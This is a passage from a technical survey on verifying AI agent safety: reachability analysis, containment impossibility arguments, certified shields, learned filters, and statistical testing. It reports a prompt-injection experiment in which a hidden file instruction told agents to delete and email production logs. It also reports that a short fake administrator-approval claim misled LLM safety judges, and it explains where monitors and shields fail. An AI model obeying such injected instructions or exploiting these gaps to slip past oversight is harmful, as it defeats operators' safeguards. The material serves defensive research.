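B(x) = x − 6 doesn't work, because the temperature can go from 6°C to 6.5°C in one step. The fridge is still safe, so a failed certificate doesn't prove that a system is unsafe. But if w can be as large as 2, the temperature can rise from 5°C to 7°C, then 8°C, then 8.5°C, so no certificate exists. The largest disturbance this fridge can tolerate indefinitely is 1.5°C.

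In continuous time, the third condition can require B to be decreasing wherever it equals zero, under every disturbance. Analysts often choose a general form for B, such as a polynomial, and have a solver find the coefficients. They must then prove that the conditions hold for all relevant states, because a sample could miss the one place where a trajectory crosses the boundary. Barrier certificates avoid the computation a grid requires, but they may cover only part of the safe set.

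### Over-approximation and false alarms

An over-approximation is a set that contains the whole reachable set but is easier to compute, such as a box with a range for each variable. If the larger set doesn't overlap F, neither does the reachable set, so a "safe" verdict is sound. If the larger set overlaps F, the verdict is "unknown", because the overlap may consist only of states that the system can't reach. Treating "unknown" as "unsafe" may therefore be a false alarm.

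For example, an agent moves money between two accounts that together hold $100, and F contains the states where the total exceeds $150. A tool that stores only a range for each account records $0 to $100 for both. It computes a possible total of $200 because the ranges don't record that one balance falls when the other rises.

Splitting the first account's range into two cases fixes this. If the first account holds $0 to $50, the second holds $50 to $100, so the total is at most $150. The same bound applies when the first account holds $50 to $100, so neither case enters F. But splitting takes much more computation as the number of variables grows, since ten ranges for each of six variables give a million cases.

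Errors can also accumulate, because each step starts from the enlarged set produced by the step before. A set that is slightly too large after one second may be useless after 40 seconds.

A single accurate simulated run that enters F proves the system unsafe, which an over-approximation cannot do, but any number of harmless runs may have missed the failure. Simulation is also a good test of the verification tool, because a simulated state outside the supposed over-approximation means that either the tool or one of the models contains an error.

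### What current tools can verify

The annual ARCH-COMP competition includes neural networks that control machines. Its tools perform closed-loop verification, in which the network's output changes the machine's state and the new state becomes the network's next input. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 benchmark problems. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, the machines have at most 12 state variables, and the horizons are 40 seconds or less. Results for three of the tools show how uneven the performance is:

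| Problem | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Verified in 3 s | Verified in 3 s | Verified in 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Verified in 33 s | Verified in 58 min | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unknown | No result listed | Unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | Verified in 412 s | Verified in 135 s | Not verified |
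| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | Verified in 2 s | Verified in 22 s | Verified in 8 s |

The difficulty depends on more than the number of variables. The docking problem has only four, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA's simulated runs look stable, but its computed set "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove safety only after halving the range of starting speeds. For the quadrotor, it needed starting ranges 100 times narrower.

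The two navigation controllers do the same job, but the developers trained the robust one on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other one. Developers who expect to need a proof should therefore plan for it during training.

The choice of E can change the verdict. In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, for one initial rate of descent, CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified the system when the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but both found a violation when the pilot always chose the worst one.

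The competition used the same 12 problems in 2025 and 2026. The returning tools' verdicts hardly changed, but JuliaReach became faster, cutting the time for one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

In another competition, VNN-COMP, tools check networks in isolation, which avoids errors that build up through the feedback loop. A typical task is to prove that no small change to an image alters its classification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. Tools earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The organizers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so if tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply an input that produces it. This rule can expose a false proof only if some tool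 finds a counterexample.

Closed-loop tools are far from handling a language-model agent. The quadrotor's controller has roughly 9,000 weights, while large language models have billions. The agent's environment also includes websites and people. For these agents, it is more practical to verify the shield and a simplified environment, and to replace the language model with the maximum over permitted actions.

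### The halting problem and the containment argument

One obstacle that faster computers won't remove is the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it eventually stops. Ray's proof about rule sets used this result, and *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies it to AI.

No procedure can always determine whether a program R, given input D, will harm humans. If such a procedure, Harm(R, D), existed, we could apply it to a program that first runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then carries out an explicitly harmful operation. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone, so the combined program causes harm exactly when T halts on I. Harm(R, D) could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

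To apply this theorem to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program, that its possible inputs include every input to such a program, and that it can perform at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. They reject restricting the machine to programs that are easier to check, because tasks such as fighting epidemics and climate change would need unrestricted programs.

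*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, disputes that last step. It points out that the theorem rules out a checker for arbitrary programs, but engineers need to check particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines and whose code is easier to verify. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containing powerful AI, also notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

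CSER is right about the logic, but many current agents don't have the design it recommends. A coding agent writes and runs new programs, so its operator can't rely on having checked every subroutine in advance. A time limit helps because it is decidable whether a program stops within an hour. The operator can run it in isolation for that long to find out. Predicting the program's effects on the outside world would still require a model.

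Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment in a way that requires more than safety: the machine must be blocked when there is reason to predict harm and allowed to act otherwise. A checker that blocks every program it can't prove harmless would be safe, but it wouldn't meet this definition because it would also block some harmless programs. If every harmful operation must pass through a shield that recognizes it, the shield can let T run and block the operation if execution ever reaches it, just as it can enforce Ray's undecidable rule sets.

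### Finite horizons make the question decidable

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies agents that remain open to correction and shutdown. For an unlimited horizon, Nayebi uses the same kind of argument as Alfonseca and colleagues to show that no general checker can correctly classify an agent that misbehaves only if some program halts. Nayebi then fixes a horizon of H steps and considers a single agent and environment, both supplied as code. The paper calls the result a "decidable island" and states that a randomized algorithm can check in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is zero.

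The proof supports a weaker conclusion than a zero probability of violations. Its algorithm simulates the pair repeatedly, adds noise to protect privacy, and reports "safe" if the estimated frequency of violations is below one in four. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass. The algorithm is a fast way to detect frequent failures.

A computer can still find an exact answer for a finite horizon by enumerating every history, if each step has finitely many outcomes. But with ten outcomes per step and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ histories. The recursion for Vₖ takes much less computation than enumeration if many histories lead to the same few states.

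Nayebi's plain-language account, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, recommends repeating short-horizon checks. This can fail if harm becomes unavoidable before it falls within a check's horizon. The car with 55 m of clear road passes a two-second check because it covers at most 40 m at 20 m/s, even though it already cannot avoid the collision. Each check should therefore also require the system to end the period inside the safe set, or inside the region that a barrier certificate protects.

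Even when a question is decidable, the calculation may take too long. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) states that verifying the safety of policies is coNP-complete. A failure is then easy to confirm once someone finds it, but no known method can quickly rule out failures in every case. Yao assumes a worst-case standard of safety and systems flexible enough to fit any yes-or-no pattern on a given number of inputs. These results describe the hardest cases, so they are compatible with the proofs that took only seconds at ARCH-COMP, where developers had chosen small networks.

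### Agents that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify a truly general AI infallibly, completely and within a practical time. "Completely" means that the algorithm must recognize every safe system and reject every unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide the safety of one fixed, finite system, though this may take far too long. Certifying a property across all possible finite hardware configurations is undecidable because their size has no upper limit, but an operator with one server doesn't need that guarantee.

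The argument about self-modification is more relevant to an operator. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and asks whether an algorithm can predict if the successor will keep a safety property. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Remaining safe after the next change is such a property if the rule preserves safety for some programs and destroys it for others, so no algorithm can predict the result for every program.

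Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not fully support the paper's conclusion that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing in what they compute. Suppose an agent can rewrite all of its own code but can't alter the shield or act without going through it. The worst-case recursion already covers every policy the agent could adopt, so no rewrite can raise the combined system's risk above the calculated level. The paper acknowledges that its theorem may not apply if designers limit the permitted modifications, and it associates such limits with shielding. The drawback is that the agent can't make improvements that require actions the shield blocks.

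An operator can also require a proof of safety for each new version, and keep the old version running until a checker accepts the proof. The operator will never adopt some safe improvements, because their proofs are too long or nobody finds them, so the method is incomplete. But the operator won't adopt an unsafe version if the proof system, the checker and the model are correct.

The results differ mainly in the programs they cover, the horizon and what they require of the checker:

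| Result | Systems covered | Horizon | What the checker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues: impossible | Arbitrary programs and inputs | Unlimited | Block harmful programs and allow all others |
| CSER: can be possible | Particular programs, designed for checking | Depends on the proof | Prove safety for the chosen program |
| Nayebi: impossible | Arbitrary agents and environments | Unlimited | Classify every pair correctly |
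| Nayebi: feasible | One encoded agent and environment at a time | Finite | Detect frequent violations by sampling |
| Gumbau Mezquita: impossible | Programs under a rule that can destroy safety | The next self-modification | Predict correctly for every program whether safety survives |

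## Guarantees and learned filters for language-model agents

Working backward from the forbidden states requires a manageable set of states, which a language model doesn't have. Its next action can depend on its entire transcript. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are about 10⁵¹ possible transcripts of only ten tokens. Karnik and Bansal (2025) point out in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* that the exact state of a running model also includes a cache of intermediate results that grows with every token. A safety proof would also apply only to a particular model, which the operator would probably replace within months.

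Researchers have responded in two ways. Some certify the interface through which the model acts and ignore the model's internals. Others train a filter to predict which outputs lead to harm. Ramnauth and colleagues describe guardrails in general as trading breadth of coverage against strength of guarantee, and these two approaches are near opposite ends of that tradeoff.

### From transcripts to facts

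Baheri and Wei certify the interface. They replace the transcript with a short list of true-or-false facts. Their file-system sandbox uses four: whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it has write permission, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has issued a destructive command. These have only 16 possible combinations. The actions are types of tool call, such as "read" or "delete", plus HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the run.

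The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The current facts and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next facts. This is the Markov assumption. The rest of the transcript may influence what the agent chooses, but not what happens once it has chosen.
- Harm is permanent, so no action leads out of an unsafe state.
- HALT always leads to a safe state, unless harm has already occurred.
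- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model issued it.

A latch satisfies the second assumption by design. The third excludes a moving car, because handing over control may cause a crash. The fourth depends on how finely the engineer divides the actions. If "delete" is a single action regardless of path, one model may use it on temporary files and the next model may use it on the customer database, so the same action has different consequences. The engineer can fix this by recording the type of path in the action or in the facts.

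For each state and action, the engineer must also list every possible next state, because the guarantee no longer holds if one is missing. Listing extra states can only loosen the bound.

### From logs to a bound

The probabilities come from logs of ordinary runs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also build shields from samples, but they use a simulator that can supply a fixed number of samples for every state and action. In ordinary runs, the agent chooses what to try, and its choices depend on earlier results. For example, an agent might stop using a tool as soon as the tool misfires. The number of observations then depends on the outcomes, so formulas that assume a fixed sample size no longer apply.

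Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by committing to a number of observations, n₀, before anyone looks at the logs. For each state and action, they use exactly the first n₀ outcomes and discard the rest. They then put a confidence set around the estimated probabilities. It contains every alternative whose differences from the estimate, added up over the possible next states, total at most

β = √( (2/n₀) · ln((2ᵏ − 2) · R/δ) ),

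where k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of combinations of state and action, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one of the confidence sets misses the truth.

In the sandbox, the radius β is about 0.064. With two possible next states, 96 combinations and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the formula is ln(2 × 96/0.05), or about 8.25. The formula uses the committed number of observations for each combination, which was 4,000. The least-visited combination that met its budget had 9,118 observations, and using that count instead would give a β of about 0.043.

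With a radius of 0.064, up to 3.2 percentage points of probability can shift from a harmless outcome to a harmful one in the worst case, because the radius counts both the amount removed and the amount added. If a call caused harm in 2% of the observations, the calculation would use a 5.2% probability of harm. It would still use 3.2% if the call had never caused harm but could have. Reducing that 3.2-point allowance to 0.1 points would take more than four million observations of the same action in the same state.

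The calculation then works backward as it did with known probabilities, except that it also assumes the worst probabilities the data allow:

Uₖ(s) = maxₐ max_q Σ q(s′) · Uₖ₋₁(s′),

where a ranges over the permitted actions and q over the confidence set for s and a. Finding the worst q only requires sorting the next states by risk and moving up to β/2 of probability from the safest to the riskiest. If a combination has fewer than n₀ observations, its confidence set contains every distribution over the listed next states, so the calculation treats an untried action as certain to cause any harm on its list.

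With confidence 1 − δ, the probability of harm within T steps is at most the value of U_T at the starting state, for every policy behind the shield. The operator can therefore replace the model without repeating the calculation, as long as the environment, tools, permissions and facts stay the same. The bound can still be too low because of random variation in the logs. At δ = 0.05, this could happen with up to one set of logs in 20, and the operator couldn't detect it from the certificate.

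### Choosing what the shield forbids

To build a shield, the algorithm starts by permitting every action and computes the bound. If the bound exceeds the limit ε, the algorithm evaluates removing the riskiest action in each state that the worst-case policy visits. It chooses a removal that brings the bound under the limit if there is one, and otherwise the removal that reduces risk most relative to how often a competent agent would use the action. It repeats this until the bound meets the limit, while trying to keep the goal reachable.

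The loss from removing a move should be measured by how much that move is used. Otherwise, trapping the agent at the start is often the way to protect it with the smallest measured loss. When loss is measured by use, the algorithm first removes moves into the hazard, which a competent agent never needs.

The procedure always ends with a certified shield. If it removes every action except HALT, the agent can only stop. Stopping is safe by assumption, so the bound is zero, which meets any limit. Baheri and Wei don't claim that their algorithm finds the least restrictive shield.

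There may be no single best shield. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can always keep risk within a limit without ever interfering with a safe policy. In a version of their example, a coin toss sends the agent to one of two states. Each state offers a safe action and a reckless action that is certain to cause harm, and the risk limit is 0.5. An agent that is reckless after only one result of the toss meets the limit, but an agent that is reckless after both always causes harm. When the coin lands heads, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done after tails. If it permits the reckless action in both states, it allows the agent that always causes harm, and if it forbids the action in either state, it interferes with an agent that meets the limit.

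Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows every safe policy and no others, so they must either define a shield more broadly or exclude such cases. In this example, Baheri and Wei's shield would have to ban one of the reckless actions outright.

### How the certificate performed

The first test was a grid of 49 squares with a forbidden block in the middle. The agent had 16 steps to cross between opposite corners, and each move slipped with probability 0.16. Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities, so they could compute the exact risk. A shield built from 12,000 logged runs, with a limit of 0.10, had a certificate of 0.072 and an exact worst-case risk of 0.009. An adversary behind the shield reached the forbidden block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs.

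The certified bound was therefore valid but eight times too high. With more logs, the bound for the same shield fell from 0.189 at 3,000 runs to 0.023 at 120,000. Some of the excess comes from discarding observations. The shield forbade 50.5% of the available state-action pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used all the data.

They also repeated the experiment on 100 independent datasets of 2,500 runs each and another 100 of 12,000 runs each. The true risk stayed within both the certificate and the limit every time. This tests the guarantee more directly than running one shield for longer, because the confidence level applies across datasets.

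In the sandbox, the agent had to make an authorized change to a production system after getting confirmation. It could cause harm by changing permissions before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending something out. The 4,000 logged runs came from a competent agent that never took either route, so the logs contained no examples of harm. From these logs, Baheri and Wei built five shields:

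| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | Share forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimated probabilities | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0, for that agent | 1 | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0 | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Assumes the worst within the confidence sets | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

A competent agent succeeded in 99% of runs with each of the five shields, so ordinary use would not have revealed that two of them gave no protection against an adversary. The shield that used the estimates as given assigned the unseen hazards a probability of zero, while the robust shield treated them as unknown and blocked them.

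Its certificate of zero risk depends heavily on the engineer's lists. If harm were a possible result of a permitted action, the radius alone would add about three percentage points of risk whenever the agent took that action. A logical search of the lists would probably have given the same result without using probabilities, so the grid is the better test of the statistics.

Baheri and Wei then tested seven controllers with the robust shield: the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), each model at two randomness settings. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. None of the 1,050 runs with the shield was unsafe, whereas without it the share of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the controller.

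Without the shield, the attack succeeded in 31 of 39 attempts against the 7-billion-parameter model at the less random setting. The shield blocked all 39 injected deletions, and the model's task success rate stayed at 55.3%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the shield raised task success from 3.3% to 38.7%. This model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the shield blocked the call and prompted the model again, the model went back to get the confirmation it had skipped. Stopping the run at the first forbidden call would have prevented this recovery. At the less random setting, the smallest model always began with the forbidden call, never succeeded and always halted safely.

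These models are small, and the attack was always the same. But the bound covers every choice the shield permits, so it still holds against a stronger attack that only changes the model's choices. It could fail if an attack changes the recorded facts or uses a tool that bypasses the shield.

### Testing the Markov assumption

If the facts are adequate, the previous state shouldn't help predict what comes next once we know the current state and action. To test this, Baheri and Wei grouped the observations for each combination of current state and action by previous state and compared the outcomes across groups. They found no significant differences in any of the 160 testable combinations on the grid or the 15 in the sandbox. When they removed the confirmation fact, four of seven combinations failed the test.

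A failed test is good evidence that the list of facts is inadequate, but passing doesn't show that the list is adequate, because the test covers only what the agent tried and only one kind of history. For example, if a server wipes its backups after every hundredth write and no fact counts the writes, the test would probably miss the problem, because the previous state carries almost no information about the count. Looking further back requires far more data. When Baheri and Wei included the previous action as well, the grid had no testable combinations left.

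An engineer can instead declare a tolerance η for how much the hidden history may change the probabilities. The tolerance adds at most Tη/2 to the bound. With the sandbox's ten steps and limit of 0.05, a tolerance of 0.01 could use up the entire limit. The largest difference in the sandbox data was 0.08, and randomly shuffling the groups could produce differences of up to about 0.20, so the logs are much too noisy to confirm a tolerance small enough to be useful.

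If the test fails and the engineer adds a fact, the final certificate must be based on new logs, because the engineer has already used the old ones to help choose the facts.

### Certifying rules instead of probabilities

LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues, also certifies the interface, but it uses logic instead of statistics. People write the rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A machine-checked theorem establishes that LeanGuard approves a call only if the call satisfies the rules. This requires no logs or Markov assumption, but LeanGuard doesn't calculate where a permitted call may lead, so the rules have to block every route to harm.

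On simulated customer-service tasks, unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, while agents behind LeanGuard executed none. Task success was 72.7% without the guard, 68.9% when the guard only refused calls, and 70.9% when it also reported which rule the call had broken. Agents later met the missing requirement for 9.1% of the refused actions with this feedback and 5.5% without it. In a separate offline test on 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, Lean found a corrected call and proved it permissible in 88 cases, typically in two milliseconds.

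On a benchmark of deliberate attacks, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the rules didn't allow agents to change anything. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, their success rate stayed almost the same. The guard also can't stop harm in the text of a reply, such as a manipulated diagnosis.

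About 13% of the calls it stopped during attacks used tools whose effects it couldn't model, such as general shell commands. Baheri and Wei's approach has the same difficulty because it needs a list of possible results for each action. A coding agent that works mainly through a shell would either be nearly useless behind such an interface or fall outside its guarantee, unless the operator replaced the shell with narrower tools.

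Some facts also require judgment. Ray studied language models as judges of whether an instruction is malicious. A standard statistical method can set a judge's threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of violations. With a 5% target, the method set thresholds at which all 23 judges blocked everything. With a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. Adding a 16-token claim of administrator approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. If such a judge supplies one of the facts, the certificate holds only as long as attackers can't mislead the judge.

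Ray also found that blocking can create new failures. In one set of 389 paired runs, a gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 other attacks succeeded only with the gate. Blocking a call changes what the agent does next. Baheri and Wei's bound accounts for this because it covers policies that react to being blocked. A learned filter has no such guarantee, so developers need to test it with the agent running.

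### Learning to recover

Pandya and colleagues built a learned filter called ReGuard for situations where stopping isn't safe. They define failure by outcomes, not by the text the agent produces. A shopping agent's margin, for example, is the budget minus the cart total, and a negative margin is a failure. A simulator provides the margin during training, but the filter's only input is text, such as a web page or a description of the road.

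The filter learns a score Q for each possible action. In the basic version, the score satisfies

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · l(s′) + γ · min{ l(s′), maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′) },

where z is the agent's internal summary of what it has observed, s′ is the next state of the world, l is the margin, and z′ and a′ are the next summary and action. With γ = 1, this is the recursion for the safety value function, which tracks the closest approach to failure under the best available actions. Standard reinforcement learning needs each update to shrink the remaining error, which a discount γ below 1 ensures. ReGuard uses 0.99.

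The discount can make the filter count an action as safe even when failure is certain. Suppose the margin is 10 until an unavoidable failure, when it becomes −1. The action that leads straight into failure has a score of −1, and the action before it has a score of 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 1, or −0.89. Ten steps before the final action, the score is about +0.05, which the filter would count as safe. The driving experiments use a version that also includes a goal to reach, and there the discount lowers scores instead of raising them.

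When the agent proposes an action with a positive score, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action that its recovery policy recommends. Training the score and the recovery policy together matters because a warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Pandya and colleagues also tried a monitor that recognized only actions leading to an immediate collision. Pairing this monitor with a separately trained recovery policy hardly improved success, even when that policy drove well on its own, because the warnings came too late.

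In the driving test, a language model steered a simulated car past two obstacles by choosing left, right or straight. These are the results when each recovery policy drove by itself:

| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with full access to the state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard is a fine-tuned model with only one billion parameters, so it is impressive that it comes within eight points of a filter with full access to the state. The gap between ReGuard and the general-purpose models may not hold today, since much stronger general-purpose models now exist.

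ReGuard's true-negative rate is more worrying. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy went on to fail, and approved the other 44%. It rejected only about 1% of the actions from which the best policy could have stayed safe, but approving unsafe actions is the more serious error for a safety filter.

The shopping test used eight starting carts and a budget of $50, and allowed at most five removals before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven carts, and the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five. Eight cases are too few to rank the methods. If the operator can block checkout, an exact check of the total would also prevent overspending, without any learning.

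ReGuard can also protect someone who acts on an AI system's advice. In one experiment, a language model played a driver, and ReGuard stepped in when the driver's intended action looked unsafe. The success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, it rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and 57.1% of runs still failed even with ReGuard. ReGuard received the correct steering action in its prompt, so the experiment tested its timing and persuasion but not its ability to find the right maneuver.

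Pandya and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, but they suggest that statistical methods could provide one after training. Their method also needs a simulator, and few companies have one that can predict how an email will affect a customer relationship.

### Looking for danger inside the model

Karnik and Bansal apply the same idea to text as a model generates it. They replace the growing cache with a fixed-length list of numbers from one of the model's internal layers, which represents the latest token. They assume that the model always picks the most likely next token. They train a small neural network to predict whether the response will become offensive. If the prediction falls below a threshold, the system tries small random changes to the internal numbers and keeps the change with the best predicted outcome.

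On average, the warnings came seven to ten tokens before the harmful completion. Steering produced safe responses to 54% to 85% of the prompts that would otherwise have led to unsafe ones, depending on the model. Some of these responses were harmless but meaningless. In one case, the model replaced a description of sexual violence with a question about being in the shoes of a snowstorm.

With Llama 2, the monitor caught 98.5% of unsafe responses but also flagged 25% of safe ones. On one test dataset, about 14% of this model's responses were unsafe. At these rates, 1,000 responses would produce about 354 warnings, 215 of them false alarms.

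The forbidden region in this work is whatever a classifier trained on tweets labels offensive. The evaluation used the same classifier to measure whether the steering worked, so it couldn't reveal harms that the classifier doesn't detect, such as polite but dangerous medical advice.

*BarrierSteer* (2026), which also steers a model's internal state, gives two reasons why such methods can't offer a worst-case guarantee. The training data are finite, so they can't cover every possible response. And an internal state that the classifier labels safe can still lead to unsafe text, because later layers and the choice of words come after the check.

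Other filters use a general-purpose language model to predict the consequences of an action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this approach with four models as agents. On office-style digital tasks, optional predictions lowered the safety score for two agents and raised it for the other two. Letting the predictions block actions raised all four safety scores, but used 6.3 times as many tokens and lowered task completion for three of the four. On household tasks, the results were mixed. Because most steps are harmless, a predictor can have high overall accuracy and still miss the dangerous ones. In a separate test, several predictors missed many more risks when they had to predict beyond the next action, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable.

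### What each approach leaves open

| Approach | Result | Requirements | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei | A bound on risk for every model behind the shield | Facts, lists of outcomes, logs and a safe way to stop | That the facts and lists are adequate |
| Sankar and colleagues | No executed call breaks the rules | Formal rules, accurate records and control of every call | That the rules prevent the harm |
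| Pandya and colleagues | Better recovery in simulation | A simulator that measures outcomes | Any limit on the failure rate |
| Karnik and Bansal | Early warnings and fewer offensive replies | Access to the model's internals and a classifier | Any limit on the failure rate |

The certified approaches depend on conditions that an operator can monitor. If the log contains an outcome that isn't on the engineer's list, the probability bound no longer applies, even if the outcome was harmless. If an action starts producing different results after a model upgrade, the action category may be too broad. Harm that no fact records is harder to notice. An agent might destroy a file through an unlisted tool while the latch stays off, so the operator also needs an independent check, such as comparing the files with a backup.

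A learned filter has no comparable list of conditions, so the operator has to compare its predictions with what happens next. Failures after high safety scores indicate that the filter is overconfident. False alarms are harder to count, because the operator can't observe what a blocked action would have done.

The operator can also check whether the predictions matter by corrupting them. When Zhao and colleagues gave one agent irrelevant explanations for blocked actions, its safety score was 3.5 points higher than with real explanations, but its task completion was 10.5 points lower. When they reversed the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 out of 100 but task completion fell to 13.7, so the reversed filter looks better only if one ignores task completion.

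An operator can combine the two approaches if stopping is safe. The learned filter can catch harms that are hard to define, while a certified shield controls the few calls that can't be undone. The shield has to come last, because its bound would no longer apply if the learned filter could replace an action after the shield had approved it. As long as the shield permits every executed action, the bound covers any policy, including a language model with a faulty learned filter.

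## What tests can and cannot show

Operators need tests whichever approach they choose. A certificate depends on facts and lists that an engineer wrote down, so testers should look for trajectories that the certificate wrongly rules out. A learned filter has no certificate, so all the evidence for it comes from tests.

A single trajectory that enters F in an admissible environment refutes the strict claim of safety. As with simulations, no number of clean runs proves the claim, unless the system is so small that testers can try every possible run. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) distinguishes showing what a system can do from showing what nobody can make it do. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance, because the possible inputs to a general-purpose system are effectively unlimited. Tests can still support the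 weaker claim that failures are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent enters F with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, testers find the value at which n clean runs would be a one-in-twenty coincidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

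| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 150 | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Baheri and Wei's 150 clean runs per controller therefore put an upper bound of 2% on each controller's failure rate. Navaie notes, only as an analogy, that commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

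The bound assumes independent runs, but 150 repetitions of the same three tasks provide much less evidence than 150 different tasks. It also assumes the tests contain the same mix of situations as real use. If only 39 of 150 runs include an attack, the bound for attacked runs is about 7%. Finally, it assumes the testers recognize every failure, and it doubles if they miss half.

Retesting can also invalidate the bound. Suppose a developer changes the agent after every failure and tests again until a version completes 150 runs without one. If every version still fails in 2% of runs, each has about a 5% chance of passing, and there is an even chance that at least one of the first 14 passes. The developer would then publish the passing result, so a report should include the earlier attempts.

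One failure in 150 runs refutes the strict claim, but it raises the upper bound on the rate only from 2% to about 3%.

### Risk over many steps

If an agent has a 0.001 chance of entering F at each step, independently of earlier steps, its chance of doing so within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If instead all the failures come from one run in a thousand that goes wrong from the start, the risk per run is 0.1%. Without any assumption about how the steps are related, the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

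Testers can avoid this problem by counting whole runs. To show that a 1,000-step run fails at most 1% of the time, they need about 300 runs without a failure, or 300,000 steps. Counting individual steps would take about as many steps and would also require the steps to be independent.

The risk at each step usually depends on what the agent has already done. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) models this with a Markov chain that has five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the probability of moving between levels from 285 runs of Claude Sonnet on simulated office and technical tasks. They then raised the matrix of these probabilities to the fifth power to forecast five steps ahead. In communication tasks,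 an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level.

They also conclude that every agent eventually violates safety if nobody supervises it. This follows from the model's design and isn't a discovery about agents. In the model, recorded exposure to data and tools never decreases, every level has some chance of leading to a higher one, and the time horizon is unlimited. The five-step forecasts are more useful, though a statistical test rejected the Markov assumption behind them. Including the previous level raised next-step prediction accuracy from 75% to 82%.

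A monitor based on these forecasts caught 36 of 38 violations in separate test runs and raised false alarms in four of 34 safe runs. But the type of task seems to explain most of this success. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task would have had almost the same rates, catching 180 of 186 violations with false alarms in 20 of 171 safe runs. The monitor does add timing, as it raised the alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation.

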